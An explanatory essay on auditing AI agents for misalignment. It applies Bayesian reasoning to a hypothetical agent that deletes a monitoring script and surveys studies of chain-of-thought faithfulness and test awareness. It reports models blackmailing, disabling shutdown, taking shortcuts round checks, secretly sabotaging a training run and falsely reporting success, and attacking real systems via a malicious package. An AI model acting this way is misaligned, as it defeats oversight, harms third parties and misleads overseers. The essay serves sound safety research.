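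*If we had a misalignment warning shot* raises a more basic concern, which it credits mostly to Jack Lindsey, that a model may not have coherent, human-like motives. It might hold a belief while producing one token and lack it at the next. One circuit might cause an action while another represents the same action as wrong. Factors that the assistant character is unaware of may also influence the underlying language model that plays it, so blackmail by the assistant would not necessarily mean that the character is unethical in general.

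The essay responds by defining a motive as a simple factor that helps explain a model's behaviour across many contexts. This resembles the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires because doing so predicts what it will do. Aditya and Gerson explain a case of deception by DeepSeek R1 as a wish to be consistent with its earlier behaviour, which the researchers had made up. If that wish is a motive in the essay's sense, R1 should deceive less often when the made-up history shows it behaving honestly.

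A motive defined in this way has a likelihood, but a single run may not identify it. The essay gives the example of models that try to appear successful. It may be impossible, or even meaningless, to say whether one such run is due to misalignment or lack of ability. If the behaviour varies with task difficulty and the amount of oversight, that pattern can provide an answer.

The definition also leaves open what the model knew, and that knowledge separates misalignment from a mistake. If one part of the agent represents its user's wish to keep the script and another part causes the deletion, there may be no single answer to whether the agent knew about that wish.

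### Clues that repeat each other

Suppose the auditor now reads the chain of thought and finds that the agent made two suspicious remarks after the deletion. It first notes that nothing is recording it any more, then writes that it is now unobserved. Each remark appears in 50 per cent of runs where the disposition caused the deletion and 5 per cent of runs where a mistake caused it, so each has a Bayes factor of 10.

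Multiplying the two factors gives 100, which would raise the even odds to 100 to 1. This is correct only if the remarks are independent given each hypothesis, meaning that once we know why the agent deleted the script, the first remark makes the second no more or less likely. In general, if R1 and R2 are the remarks and we consider only runs with a deletion, the combined factor is

[P(R1 | D) / P(R1 | M)] × [P(R2 | D and R1) / P(R2 | M and R1)]

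The second remark restates the first. If an agent that has written the first is equally likely to restate it whatever caused the deletion, the second ratio is 1 and the combined factor is only 10. In an intermediate case, 80 per cent of agents with the disposition go on to write the second remark, compared with 40 per cent of mistaken ones, and the combined factor is 20.

*Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* uses medical tests to illustrate the problem of dependent clues. If a test misses a patient's illness once, the same kind of test will probably miss it again, so a second negative result adds little. A different kind of test is more useful because it is less likely to fail for the same reason. Likewise, *If we had a misalignment warning shot* advises investigators who lack decisive proof to combine pieces of evidence that could not all be misleading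 for the same reason.

When several remarks share a cause, that limits how strongly they can support a hypothesis together. Suppose that in 1 in 25 mistaken deletions, the project folder contains a story about a rogue AI and the agent repeats every suspicious phrase in it. The probability of seeing all the remarks is then at least 1 in 25 under the mistake hypothesis and at most 1 under the disposition hypothesis, so their combined Bayes factor cannot exceed 25. An auditor who found five remarks and multiplied their separate factors would get 100,000 if each factor were 10.

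### How faithfully a chain of thought reports causes

The factor of 10 for each remark was also a guess, and the right value depends on how well the text reflects what caused the action. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls a chain of thought faithful if it includes all the important causes of what the model did and correctly describes how they fit together, even if it doesn't describe every internal computation.

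*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways a model's written reasoning can fail to show how it reached its answer. The model may settle on an answer and then write reasons to justify it. It may need to write the text to reach the answer, even though the words do not describe the computation. It may also hide information in its choice of words. Researchers look for invented justifications by planting a hint and checking whether the model acknowledges the hint's influence. They alter the text to see whether the model depends on it, and reword it without changing its apparent meaning to look for hidden information. No single test detects all these failures.

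Tests with planted hints have found that models often fail to mention the hint in their chain of thought. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39 per cent. They add that other researchers think such tests can overstate unfaithfulness. Both models are also now old. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent with the disposition reveals its motive in 25 per cent of deletions and that a mistaken agent never writes anything similar. A chain of thought that does not mention the motive then has a Bayes factor of 0.75, which would lower even odds on the disposition only to 3 to 4.

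Models can also describe a process they did not use. Barez and colleagues cite a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model's internal activity showed that it partly relied on something like a table of memorised sums, but when asked, it described adding the digits and carrying the one, as taught in school. An agent might similarly give a human-sounding motive for a deletion that had another cause.

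Other experiments show that a plan in the chain of thought can cause an action on files, at least in small models. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) used pairs of histories, one with a file locked and one with it unlocked. When Qwen3-8B wrote its own reasoning, it never moved the locked file. When the researchers replaced that reasoning with reasoning written for the unlocked version, the model moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs. A slightly larger model did so in 41 of 104.

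*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task, but that models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. Deleting a file takes little reasoning, so an auditor should trust remarks about the deletion less than a long calculation that the agent could only have done by writing it out. Remarks written after the deletion cannot have caused it.

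A remark also can't help tell two causes apart if the model would have written it in either case. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) found that most of the models it tested gave very similar step-by-step reasoning when they reached opposite conclusions on the same question, and only the final attribution changed. Asking the agent once afterwards may not settle the matter either, because models' explanations of themselves can vary from run to run (*From Plausible to Actionable*, 2026).

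Such explanations do contain information, however. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models predicted what a model would do, with and without seeing its explanation of an earlier answer. For the best-performing models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions, and the conclusion was the same for chains of thought. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarises earlier research as showing that models trained to reason are more faithful than others but far from perfect.

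An auditor can also misread a faithful text. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked a panel of three AI models to judge analyses of security flaws. The panel saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and the correct answer, but classed only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. In another experiment, an AI monitor could tell when a hint had changed a model's answer, but so could a simple rule that looked only at the answer. The monitor's success therefore did not show that the reasoning had revealed the cause.

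Evidence from older models may not apply to the newest ones. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its chain of thought and better at controlling what it writes there. Most of the evidence that it can evade monitoring comes from tests where researchers told it to, and OpenAI has seen no sign of reasoning hidden in ordinary text. Davies and Bearman note that Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in its models, though less in more powerful ones, and that no leading developer publishes a full set of faithfulness tests. Investigators therefore have to estimate the Bayes factor of a remark, or of its absence, separately for each model.

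### Acting on a low probability

A developer can act on the possibility that an agent is misaligned without believing that it is. The right action also depends on the downsides of each option and the harm that a mistake would cause.

Suppose, using invented figures, that further study has left the probability of the disposition at 1 in 1,000. If the agent has it and the developer does nothing, the developer will eventually lose 10 million dollars. Sturdy protection would prevent this loss but costs 2 million dollars, so it is worth buying only if the probability is at least 20 per cent. An investigation costs 2,000 dollars. It detects the disposition half the time when it is present and wrongly reports it in 1 in 10,000 cases when it is absent.

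| Policy | Expected cost in dollars |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10,000 |
| Buy the protection now | 2,000,000 |
| Investigate, and buy the protection only if the investigation finds the disposition | 8,200 |

The last figure is the sum of 2,000 dollars for the investigation, about 1,200 for the chance of having to buy the protection, and 5,000 for the chance that the investigation misses the disposition. The developer should therefore investigate, despite being 99.9 per cent sure that the deletion was a mistake. On these assumptions, an investigation is worth its cost whenever the probability of the disposition is above about 1 in 1,800.

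Some investigations are much cheaper. Karvonen and colleagues built an automated system that changes a model's prompt in 5 to 15 ways, samples new responses each time and checks whether the behaviour changes. One investigation costs about 1 to 2 dollars in AI model fees, though reconstructing a coding agent's entire working environment would probably cost more. If the investigation in the example cost 2 dollars and was just as accurate, it would be worthwhile at any probability above about 1 in 20,000. The threshold falls by a smaller proportion than the price, because a false alarm would still lead the developer to buy protection it did not need.

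An investigation's accuracy can therefore matter more than its price. If it wrongly reported the disposition in 1 case in 100, a positive result would raise the probability from 1 in 1,000 to only about 5 per cent. This is below the 20 per cent at which the protection is worth buying, so the developer would make the same decision whatever the investigation found. Even a 2-dollar investigation would be a waste of money, unless a positive result led to a more thorough one.

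Developers also have many options between doing nothing and withdrawing a model, as *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out. They can monitor the agent more closely, even if that makes it less useful, or give their safety team more staff and computing power. Each option becomes worth taking at a different probability of misalignment. A developer should save the complete log and a copy of the agent's files even when everyone thinks the deletion was a mistake. Saving them takes very little effort, and the incident may be impossible to reproduce without them.

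## Tests that tell the explanations apart

In the invented case, the disposition and a mistake are equally probable explanations of the deletion. If the developer has saved the agent's log and files, the auditor can gather more evidence by putting the agent back in the same situation, changing one thing and seeing what it does. This helps only if the two hypotheses predict different results. If the auditor blocked the delete command, for example, the script would survive under either hypothesis, so its survival would not favour either one.

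Repeating the job from the beginning would not help much either. An agent with the disposition leaves the script alone in 9 runs out of 10, and a mistaken agent almost always leaves it alone too, so a run without a deletion has a Bayes factor of about 0.9. The auditor should instead restart the run just before the agent deleted the script and add a note from the developer saying that the script is needed. A mistaken agent would learn this from the note, whereas an agent with the disposition already knew that its developer wanted the script.

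Suppose the odds on the disposition start even, and use these invented figures: a mistaken agent stops after reading the note with probability 0.9, and an agent with the disposition stops with probability 0.3. If the agent stops, the Bayes factor is 0.3/0.9, and the odds on the disposition fall to 1 to 3. If it deletes the script again, the Bayes factor is 0.7/0.1, and the odds rise to 7 to 1.

The auditor can calculate in advance how much the test is likely to change the probability of the disposition. If the auditor starts from even odds, the agent has a 60 per cent chance of stopping, which would lower the probability to 25 per cent, and a 40 per cent chance of deleting the script, which would raise it to 87.5 per cent. Weighted by their chances, these two probabilities average 50 per cent, which is where the auditor started. The average equals the starting probability for every test,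 so an auditor who feels sure that a test will clear the agent should already believe that the agent is innocent.

### Why ten reruns are not ten tests

If the agent stops, the disposition still has a probability of 25 per cent. That is above the 20 per cent at which the developer would buy expensive protection, so the auditor may want to run the test again. If the agent stopped in ten reruns and each result counted as independent evidence, the odds of the disposition would fall to 1 to 59,049.

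That calculation is wrong if the agent responds to the note in the same way every time. Suppose that 30 per cent of agents with the disposition always obey the note and the rest never do, while 90 per cent of mistaken agents always understand it and the rest never do. The first rerun shows how this agent responds, so the other nine add nothing and the Bayes factor is still 1/3 after ten stops.

Real agents vary more than this, so a few reruns would help check that the first result was not a fluke. But reruns only measure how often this agent stops when it reads this note. The auditor would still not know whether it stops because it has understood its mistake or because it obeys direct orders.

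To separate these explanations, the auditor could replace the recording script with one that is just as slow and looks just as much like leftover code, but records nothing. An agent that deletes leftover code should delete this script too, whereas one that removes monitoring has no reason to. If a mistaken agent would delete it with probability 0.8 and an agent with the disposition would do so with probability 0.2, a deletion has a Bayes factor of 1/4 for the disposition. If the two tests are also independent given each hypothesis, the odds of the disposition fall from 1:3 to 1:12. Its probability is then about 8 per cent, and the developer can do without the expensive protection.

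### How model forensics proceeds

The 2026 paper on model forensics that first appeared as *Model Incrimination* applies this kind of reasoning to real models. It introduces six environments in which models, acting as agents, do something concerning. The researchers first read the chain of thought for hypotheses about the cause, then test them by changing the prompt or the environment. Because nobody knows the true cause, they accept an explanation when independent experiments agree on it.

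The researchers concluded that Kimi K2 Thinking takes shortcuts because it has a real disposition towards less effort. They also found that reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the developer did not intend) is strategic in frontier models but not in weaker ones. They consider these simple methods highly effective, but say some questions need better ones.

Changing only one feature of a prompt is hard. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists three common problems. An edit may remove only part of the feature under study, or it may alter something else by accident. Two features may also interact, so that removing one has no effect until the other is also removed.

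Aditya and Gerson ran into the last problem with the funding email, to which Kimi K2.5 added its concerns about surveillance in 65 per cent of runs. When they replaced the surveillance material with something mundane, the rate fell to zero, which confirmed that this material was the trigger. To find the motive, they then removed the ethical content, which lowered the rate to 35 per cent, about three times the effect of any other single change. The rate fell to about 3 per cent only when they removed several motives together. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden made a difference only after they had removed several other motives, so testing each feature separately would have made the country seem irrelevant.

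The recipient of the email mattered too. Kimi disclosed the surveillance in 88 per cent of emails to the company's board, 29 per cent of those to a reporter, 23 per cent of those to a regulator and 11 per cent of those to landlords. A model with purely ethical motives should have told the regulator more often, so Aditya and Gerson infer that the recipient's financial stake matters. But a board, unlike a landlord, also has authority over the company, so changing the recipient changes more than the financial stake.

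Kimi's own explanations would have been a poor guide to the cause of its behaviour. It endorsed many motives at once, and ethical concern was not the most common, even though removing the ethical content had the largest effect.

### Kimi K2 Thinking's shortcut

The case in which Kimi K2 Thinking avoided fixing errors shows how the full protocol works. Kimi is prompted to set up an automatic check on a code library, add a small marker file and commit it (save it to the project's official history). The check detects type errors, such as code that treats text as a number. The library already contains many of these, so the check blocks the commit. Kimi can either fix them all or violate the prompt by getting round the check, which it does in 13 per cent of runs.

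In its chain of thought, Kimi often remarked that fixing the errors would be a lot of work, or claimed that its own approach was more proper than the user's. This suggested that it was avoiding effort. If so, it should take the shortcut less often when there are fewer errors to fix. The researchers reduced the number of errors, and the rate of shortcut-taking fell smoothly, as predicted.

This result fits laziness well, but a model that gets confused by a long list of errors would also do better with a short one. The researchers therefore tested the specific hypothesis that Kimi mistakenly thought it was not supposed to fix the errors. If Kimi had thought this, it should sometimes have said so when they described the situation in the third person and asked what to do, but it never did.

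However, a model's answer to a question may not match what it does during a task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited transcripts of a real incident and found that the model often continued an attack that it said, when asked, would harm a real person. Kimi's answers make an honest misunderstanding less likely because they show that it could work out what the user wanted, but it may not have had this in mind when it took the shortcut.

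The researchers then tested whether Kimi knew that its developer would disapprove. They let it choose between a narrow review of its work, which would miss the shortcut, and a broad one, which would catch it. If Kimi wanted to hide what it had done, it should have chosen the narrow review more often after taking the shortcut than after fixing all the errors. The researchers never saw this pattern.

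They do not consider this strong evidence of innocence. Kimi might have suspected a test, or the choice of review might have confused it. It might also have known that the shortcut was wrong but been unwilling to cover it up. They conclude that the laziness is real and that they have no substantial evidence of misalignment, but say they could easily be wrong.

How much such a null result counts depends on how often the test would have caught a model that knew. Suppose a model that does not know never shows the pattern. If a model that knows shows it with probability 0.2, its absence lowers even odds that the model knew to only 4 to 5. If the probability is 0.9, the odds fall to 1 to 10. The researchers could estimate this probability with a positive control, for example by telling a model to hide its shortcuts and checking how often it chooses the narrow review.

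If a prediction fails and there was no such control, *If we had a misalignment warning shot* advises investigators to assume the experiment was badly constructed and to change their minds very little. This is sensible for a single crude test, but if investigators count every success as strong support and blame every failure on the test, a favourite hypothesis can only gain support. They can avoid this by estimating how sensitive the test is before running it.

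### Blackmail and shutdown reconsidered

Two of the best-known examples of apparent self-preservation look different after experiments that changed the instructions. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* summarises these experiments and includes both examples among its ten benign cases.

Hopman and colleagues studied models that blackmail people when facing deletion. The prompt told the model to analyse its situation and "what that situation implies for your ability to continue pursuing your goals". Claude Opus 4.1 used blackmail in 86 per cent of runs with this instruction and 18 per cent without it.

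The experiment rules out the idea that the threat of deletion alone produces blackmail at close to the original rate. Self-preservation remains a possible explanation, because the rate would fall without the instruction whether the instruction had given the model a new reason for blackmail or brought out an inclination it already had.

Macar and colleagues found that sentences about self-preservation in the model's reasoning had a negligible effect on the rate of blackmail. This is evidence against a self-preservation motive that works through the written reasoning, but a motive that never appears there could still affect what the model does. A more direct test would keep the instruction and remove the threat of deletion. If the instruction is enough on its own, blackmail should remain common.

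In the shutdown case, models were solving maths problems when they learned they would be shut down. Some disabled the shutdown mechanism despite instructions to allow the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda found that the models were unsure whether to obey this instruction or finish the problems. When the two researchers stated that the shutdown instruction took priority, the models stopped resisting.

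This clarification resembles the note telling the coding agent that the script is needed. A drive for self-preservation strong enough to override a clear order should have kept affecting behaviour after the clarification, so the result is good evidence against such a drive in that setting. It doesn't rule out a weaker drive that affects behaviour only when instructions leave room for it, because the clarification would have removed that drive's effect too.

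*Position* attributes much of the resistance to two different causes, ambiguous instructions and incentives to complete the task. A model that cannot tell which instruction matters more has made a mistake. A model that understands the shutdown instruction but ignores it to finish its work is knowingly going against its user's wishes, even if it has no interest in its own survival. Clarifying the priorities could stop both, so the experiment cannot show which occurred, but it does show developers how to prevent the behaviour in this setting.

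### Comparing rates across conditions

Both experiments are informative because they compare the same behaviour under two conditions. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) argues that such comparisons distinguish between explanations better than the rate of a behaviour alone. If researchers keep adjusting a scenario until a model resists shutdown, the model may have a general tendency towards self-preservation, or a suitable prompt may be able to push it into almost anything. Varying whether the model is under threat helps to separate these two explanations.

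A low rate can be just as ambiguous. A new model that rarely interferes with shutdown may care less about its survival, or it may have become less inclined to interfere with any process that people have set up. The two explanations lead to different expectations about threats that do not look like a shutdown. Researchers can also compare how often the model interferes when doing so would save it with how often it interferes when its survival is not affected.

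The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, built 11 environments in which a model can do something people would disapprove of. In one, an assistant chooses which workplace messages a chief executive should see, and can suppress a message that recommends discontinuing the assistant. The researchers varied 12 factors. Six, such as a threat of replacement or the prospect of human review, are strategic, meaning they affect whether the behaviour would serve the model's goals. The other six include the date, irrelevant filler text and instructions to act independently.

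Using more than 600,000 samples from 23 models, the researchers estimated how much each factor changes the odds of the behaviour. If F1 to F12 are the factors, their model is

odds of the behaviour = exp(b + c1(F1) + … + c12(F12))

where b sets the starting level for a particular model and environment, and each c is the effect of one factor. Because the effects add up inside the exponential, each factor multiplies the odds by a fixed amount. A rise from 1 to 5 per cent and a rise from 50 to 54 per cent are both four percentage points, but the first multiplies the odds by about 5.2 and the second by only 1.2. On this scale, removing the instruction about goals cut Claude Opus 4.1's odds of blackmail by a factor of 28.

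Strategic and non-strategic factors explained the behaviour about equally well. The researchers found no sign that strategic factors matter more, or less, in more capable models. The clearest trend was that more capable models respond more strongly to a conflict between their goals and those of the people they work for, although models varied a lot.

These results do not fit the simple view that models misbehave mainly to serve their goals. But the "about equally" result depends partly on which factors the researchers chose and how forcefully they presented them, since a blunt instruction is likely to have more effect than a hint about human review. The researchers call the division into strategic and non-strategic factors a judgement call. The formula also assumes that the factors do not interact, so it would miss an effect like the one in the funding email, where the country mattered only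 after other motives were gone.

*Propensity Inference* also warns against circular analysis. Suppose researchers start with a scenario that threatens a model, see no misbehaviour, and keep rewriting the scenario until they do. They then remove the threat, and misbehaviour becomes less common. That drop would be expected even if the threat had no special importance, because they tuned the rest of the scenario to produce misbehaviour with the threat in place. The study reduced this problem by testing its rewrites on random combinations of factors and randomly chosen models.

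The same concern applies to the blackmail experiment if the original scenario was tuned with the instruction in it. Removing another line of similar length instead would be a control. If this lowered the blackmail rate almost as much as removing the instruction about goals did, that instruction would be less important than it seems.

An auditor can also run comparisons on the coding agent. Suppose it deletes the script in 80 per cent of restarted runs. The auditor can learn little about the cause from this figure, because a persistent confusion could produce it as easily as a disposition. The auditor could add a second recording that the agent can see but cannot delete. The rate should then fall if the agent wants to avoid being recorded, since deleting the script would no longer achieve that, but stay close to 80 per cent if the agent takes the script for leftover code.

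The agent might also behave differently because its actions affect someone else. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheated at puzzles and that prompting hardly helped, but that most of the cheating stopped when its opponent was human. The researchers would have been more worried if the cheating had continued.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

*Position* argues that researchers need different kinds of evidence for claims about what a model does, claims about the practical effect of that behaviour, and claims about its causes inside the model. A log may be enough to show that an agent deleted a script. To show that it deletes scripts because they monitor it, researchers must compare how it treats other scripts and how it behaves in other circumstances. To show that a particular internal representation causes the deletion, they must alter that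 representation and see whether the behaviour changes.

Many studies make one kind of claim but give evidence for another. *Position* traces this partly to words like "deception", which describe human mental states and have no agreed definition for models. The same deceptive-looking output could come from an ambiguous instruction, role-play, a habit of finishing the task, or a real internal goal.

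Measurements can also be less reliable than they seem. One deception benchmark reported that human reviewers agreed with its labels 97.1 per cent of the time, but *Position* found that 18 per cent of its scenarios lacked the facts needed to decide whether an answer was deceptive. Probes meant to detect deception inside a model can also react to honest text that contains high-stakes vocabulary or a villainous character. Such a probe might respond to the coding agent simply because the log contains words like "monitoring" and "delete".

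The paper presents its standards as a shared vocabulary rather than a barrier to publication. They fit well with a Bayesian calculation because a control experiment can measure the likelihood under a rival hypothesis.

### Audits with a known answer

In none of these investigations could the investigators check their conclusion against the truth. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model to have a particular objective and asking investigators who do not know the objective to find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit the errors of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal this. Three of four teams discovered the objective. The fourth had no access to the model's internal workings or training data.

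Testing an audit on a single model can show that the audit can succeed, but not how often it does. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country. The researchers also trained the models not to confess when asked. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also uses models with known planted behaviours, but as training examples to teach a language model to describe what it has learned.

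In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) tested an indirect way of getting a confession on 14 of the AuditBench models. They had each model answer ordinary chat questions, then trained a copy of the original model without the hidden behaviour, called the student, to imitate the answers. They hoped the student would pick up the behaviour more readily than the habit of hiding it. The table gives the average share of answers that revealed the behaviour. The students' figures are from the stage of training at which each confessed most.

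| Prompt | Model with the planted behaviour | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Generic description of the assistant | 4% | 16% |
| Encouragement to be honest | 7% | 40% |
| Direct question about hidden behaviour | 22% | 65% |

The judge that produced these figures knew the right answer, so the researchers also tried an auditor that did not. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 three random answers to the most direct prompt and asked it to describe the hidden behaviour or conclude that there was none. It identified at least the topic 78 per cent of the time for the students and 38 per cent for the original models.

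A detection rate is of little use without a false-alarm rate, so the researchers repeated the procedure with a model that had no planted behaviour. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at most 1.5 per cent of the resulting student's answers looked like a confession. For the other two, forming emotional bonds with users and promoting the model's developer, the figure was 16.5 per cent. When pressed to name a hidden goal, a model with no planted behaviour often made up one of this kind.

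These rates can serve as likelihoods. Students that really had learned to promote their developer confessed in 97 per cent of answers, so one such confession has a Bayes factor of about 6. For a behaviour with the average confession rate of 65 per cent and a false alarm rate of 1.5 per cent, the factor is about 43. An auditor who presses a coding agent to explain why it deleted a script should expect some agents to give a motive they did not have, especially one that comes readily to mind.

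Planted objectives may be easier to find than ones that develop during ordinary training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) shows that training a model on a narrow subject leaves strong traces in its internal activity, which simple tools can read. An objective that developed gradually might leave no such traces. Prasanna and colleagues add that no existing model built for this kind of research reliably uses strategy to evade audits. Investigators may therefore do worse against a model that was trying to mislead them than their scores on these models suggest.

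Most of these audits also examine what a model tends to do, whereas the auditor of the deleted script wants to know why an agent did one particular thing. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* proposes an exercise closer to this. Two agents are each given the task of repaying a friend. One has secret instructions to send the money to an address that differs from the friend's by a single letter. The other does the task normally, and the researchers then edit its record so that the wrong address appears throughout. Both seem to have sent money to the same wrong address, but only the first did so knowingly. A good investigation should incriminate the first agent and clear the second. The essay calls this version crude, but with enough such pairs, researchers could measure how often an investigation gets each kind of case right.

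### When the model recognises the test

All these methods provide weaker evidence if the model realises it is being tested. Aditya and Gerson distinguish two kinds of awareness. In evaluation awareness, a model works out what the test is meant to measure and adjusts its behaviour. In simulation awareness, it only notices that the situation seems artificial. Simulation awareness is less of a problem, because a model that does not know what researchers are looking for has no clear way to influence the result. In the funding email experiment, Kimi K2.5 sometimes remarked that it might be in a test, but it behaved almost identically when it did not.

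A similar comparison was less conclusive for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) cast it as the main research agent on a fictional project at Google DeepMind. Gemini had objected to the project team's plan for a training run that would remove a model's internal representations of introspection. In one run, it decided it had to "intervene subtly". It put zeros in place of the data that would have removed the representations, reported that the training had gone well, and admitted the change only when the project leader questioned it directly.

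Gemini interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid this in 11 of them. In the run described, the plan in its reasoning makes an ordinary mistake very unlikely, but Gemini could have been playing a role in what it thought was fiction. It mentioned in 12 of the 20 runs that it might be in a test, more often than any other model. It hid its interference in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. These rates are similar, but the samples are tiny, and a model can suspect a test without writing it down. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that produce failures, so they warn against reading much into the differences between models.

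Awareness of being tested can also make a model look better. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested models on simulated cybersecurity tasks based on 100 scenarios. Claude Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task in 60 per cent of runs, compared with 1 per cent for Claude Opus 5, 0.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. But Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of alignment in only 2 per cent of runs, and the newer Claude models considered this much more often. The researchers cannot tell whether the newer models are better aligned or just better at recognising such tests.

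GPT-6 Astra raised a different problem, because in 89 per cent of runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated. It was right, but models also make such claims mistakenly. OpenAI has found signs of simulation awareness in 0.76 per cent of its internal traffic, where the work is real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even if the model believed nothing was real.

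The invented case shows how much an agent's awareness of being tested can weaken the evidence. Suppose that half of all agents with the disposition recognise the auditor's tests and then behave exactly as a mistaken agent would. The average probability that an agent with the disposition stops after reading the note is then 0.6 instead of 0.3. If the agent stops, even odds on the disposition fall only to 2 to 3, and if it repeats the deletion, they rise only to 4 to 1.

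Awareness of being tested also makes separate tests depend on each other, because an agent that recognises one test will probably recognise the other and behave innocently in both. If an agent stops after reading the note and then deletes the harmless replacement script, the odds that it has the disposition are 1 to 12 without awareness. With awareness, the probability of both results is 0.39 for an agent with the disposition and 0.72 for a mistaken one, so the odds fall only to about 1 to 2.

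More tests of this kind would hardly help. Half of the agents with the disposition would pass any number of them as easily as a mistaken agent would, so the Bayes factor can't fall below one half. From even odds, the probability of the disposition can't drop below 1 in 3, and the developer would have to buy the protection whatever the results. The auditor would need tests that fewer than a quarter of agents with the disposition recognise to bring that probability below 20 per cent.

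The original deletion has less of this weakness because it happened during an ordinary job. The auditor should therefore keep the follow-up tests as close to that job as possible, with the same files, the same request and working tools. The note about the script could be a comment that the developer might have left in the project's setup file. A message that arrives just as the agent is about to delete the script would be much easier to recognise as a test.

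## Two incidents of 2026 and the motives inferred from them

In the summer of 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had attacked real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The logs showed in detail what the models did, but investigators had to infer why.

### A malicious package on PyPI

In an exercise, Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company's system and retrieve a piece of secret text. According to the prompt, it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python users install software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms that check new packages. One of these firms leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter the firm's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

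There are three obvious explanations. The model may have believed that everything it reached was simulated, in which case it made a mistake. It may have known that the systems were real and gone ahead anyway, which would be misalignment. Or it may not have cared whether they were real, in which case it knew that it might be harming someone.

Anthropic initially preferred the first explanation. On 30 July it called this and two similar incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", as Forkast reported. (A harness is the software that runs a model during a test.) In September Anthropic published a longer assessment, in which it withdrew that judgement and wrote that it had relied too heavily on the model's statements about its beliefs.

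### The model's reasoning and its surroundings

In its chain of thought, Mythos 5 treated what it found as part of a simulation in 72 per cent of its actions and ignored whether it was simulated in 27 per cent. It clearly recognised a sign of the real internet only three times. After one of these, it wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would not be acceptable, but then that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated.

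These remarks are more probable if the model believed it was in a simulation than if it was indifferent to whether it was, since an indifferent model would have less reason to keep mentioning the simulation. They are weaker evidence against the hypothesis that the model knew the systems were real, because a model that knew this but wanted to finish its task might have used the simulation as an excuse.

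Anthropic then showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, without the rest of the log. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to come from real systems. The model could therefore recognise the signs of a real system, which makes an honest mistake less likely. This evidence is largely independent of the chain of thought, because it concerns the model's surroundings rather than its account of them.

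But the original model, unlike the copies, had read the assurance that there was no internet access, and many of its training environments really were simulations, so it had good reason to expect another one. Suppose, with invented figures, that this justified odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of a simulation. Ten independent results, each three times as probable on the real internet, would change the odds to about 59 to 1 in favour of reality. But a sufficiently elaborate simulation could reproduce all ten. If 1 simulation in 100 can do this, the results can favour reality by a factor of at most 100, which leaves odds of at least 10 to 1 in favour of a simulation.

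Even at odds of 10 to 1 in favour of a simulation, there would be a 9 per cent chance of attacking real people, enough that the model should have stopped or investigated. Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether the internet was real. This favours indifference, but a model certain that it was in a simulation would not have tested either, so the strength of this evidence depends partly on how confident the model's reasoning was. An internal research model involved in another of the incidents did run such tests, and used about 50,000 tokens on the question before reaching the same wrong conclusion.

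### Asking the model what it believed

Anthropic also stopped the log at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it decided to upload the package, up to about 88 per cent of its answers acknowledged that they might. By the time it published the package, more than 1,000 actions later, its answers almost never did. The model may therefore have started with doubts and lost them, in which case no single explanation covers the whole run.

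The answers also depended on how Anthropic asked. In another experiment, the model gave an acknowledgement only 10 per cent of the time when asked a similar question just before it committed to its plan. Telling the model that its answer would remain private raised the rate from 13 to 27 per cent. A sincere believer would have no reason to answer differently in private, so this result slightly favours knowledge or suppressed doubt.

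When the model admitted that it might be causing harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56 per cent of cases, the model withdrew the admission and insisted that the environment was simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7 per cent. These contradictions make it less likely that the model honestly believed the environment was simulated, but its answers are not independent of its chain of thought, because the same bias could have shaped both.

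Evidence from inside the model depends less on what the model says about itself. Anthropic examined 234 actions in which the model had called its environment simulated, using a tool that turns the model's internal activity into written descriptions. In 44 of them, the descriptions indicated that the environment was real. This result is more likely if the model knew or suspected that the environment was real, but the tool can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic considers its internal evidence inconclusive.

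### Making reality clearer

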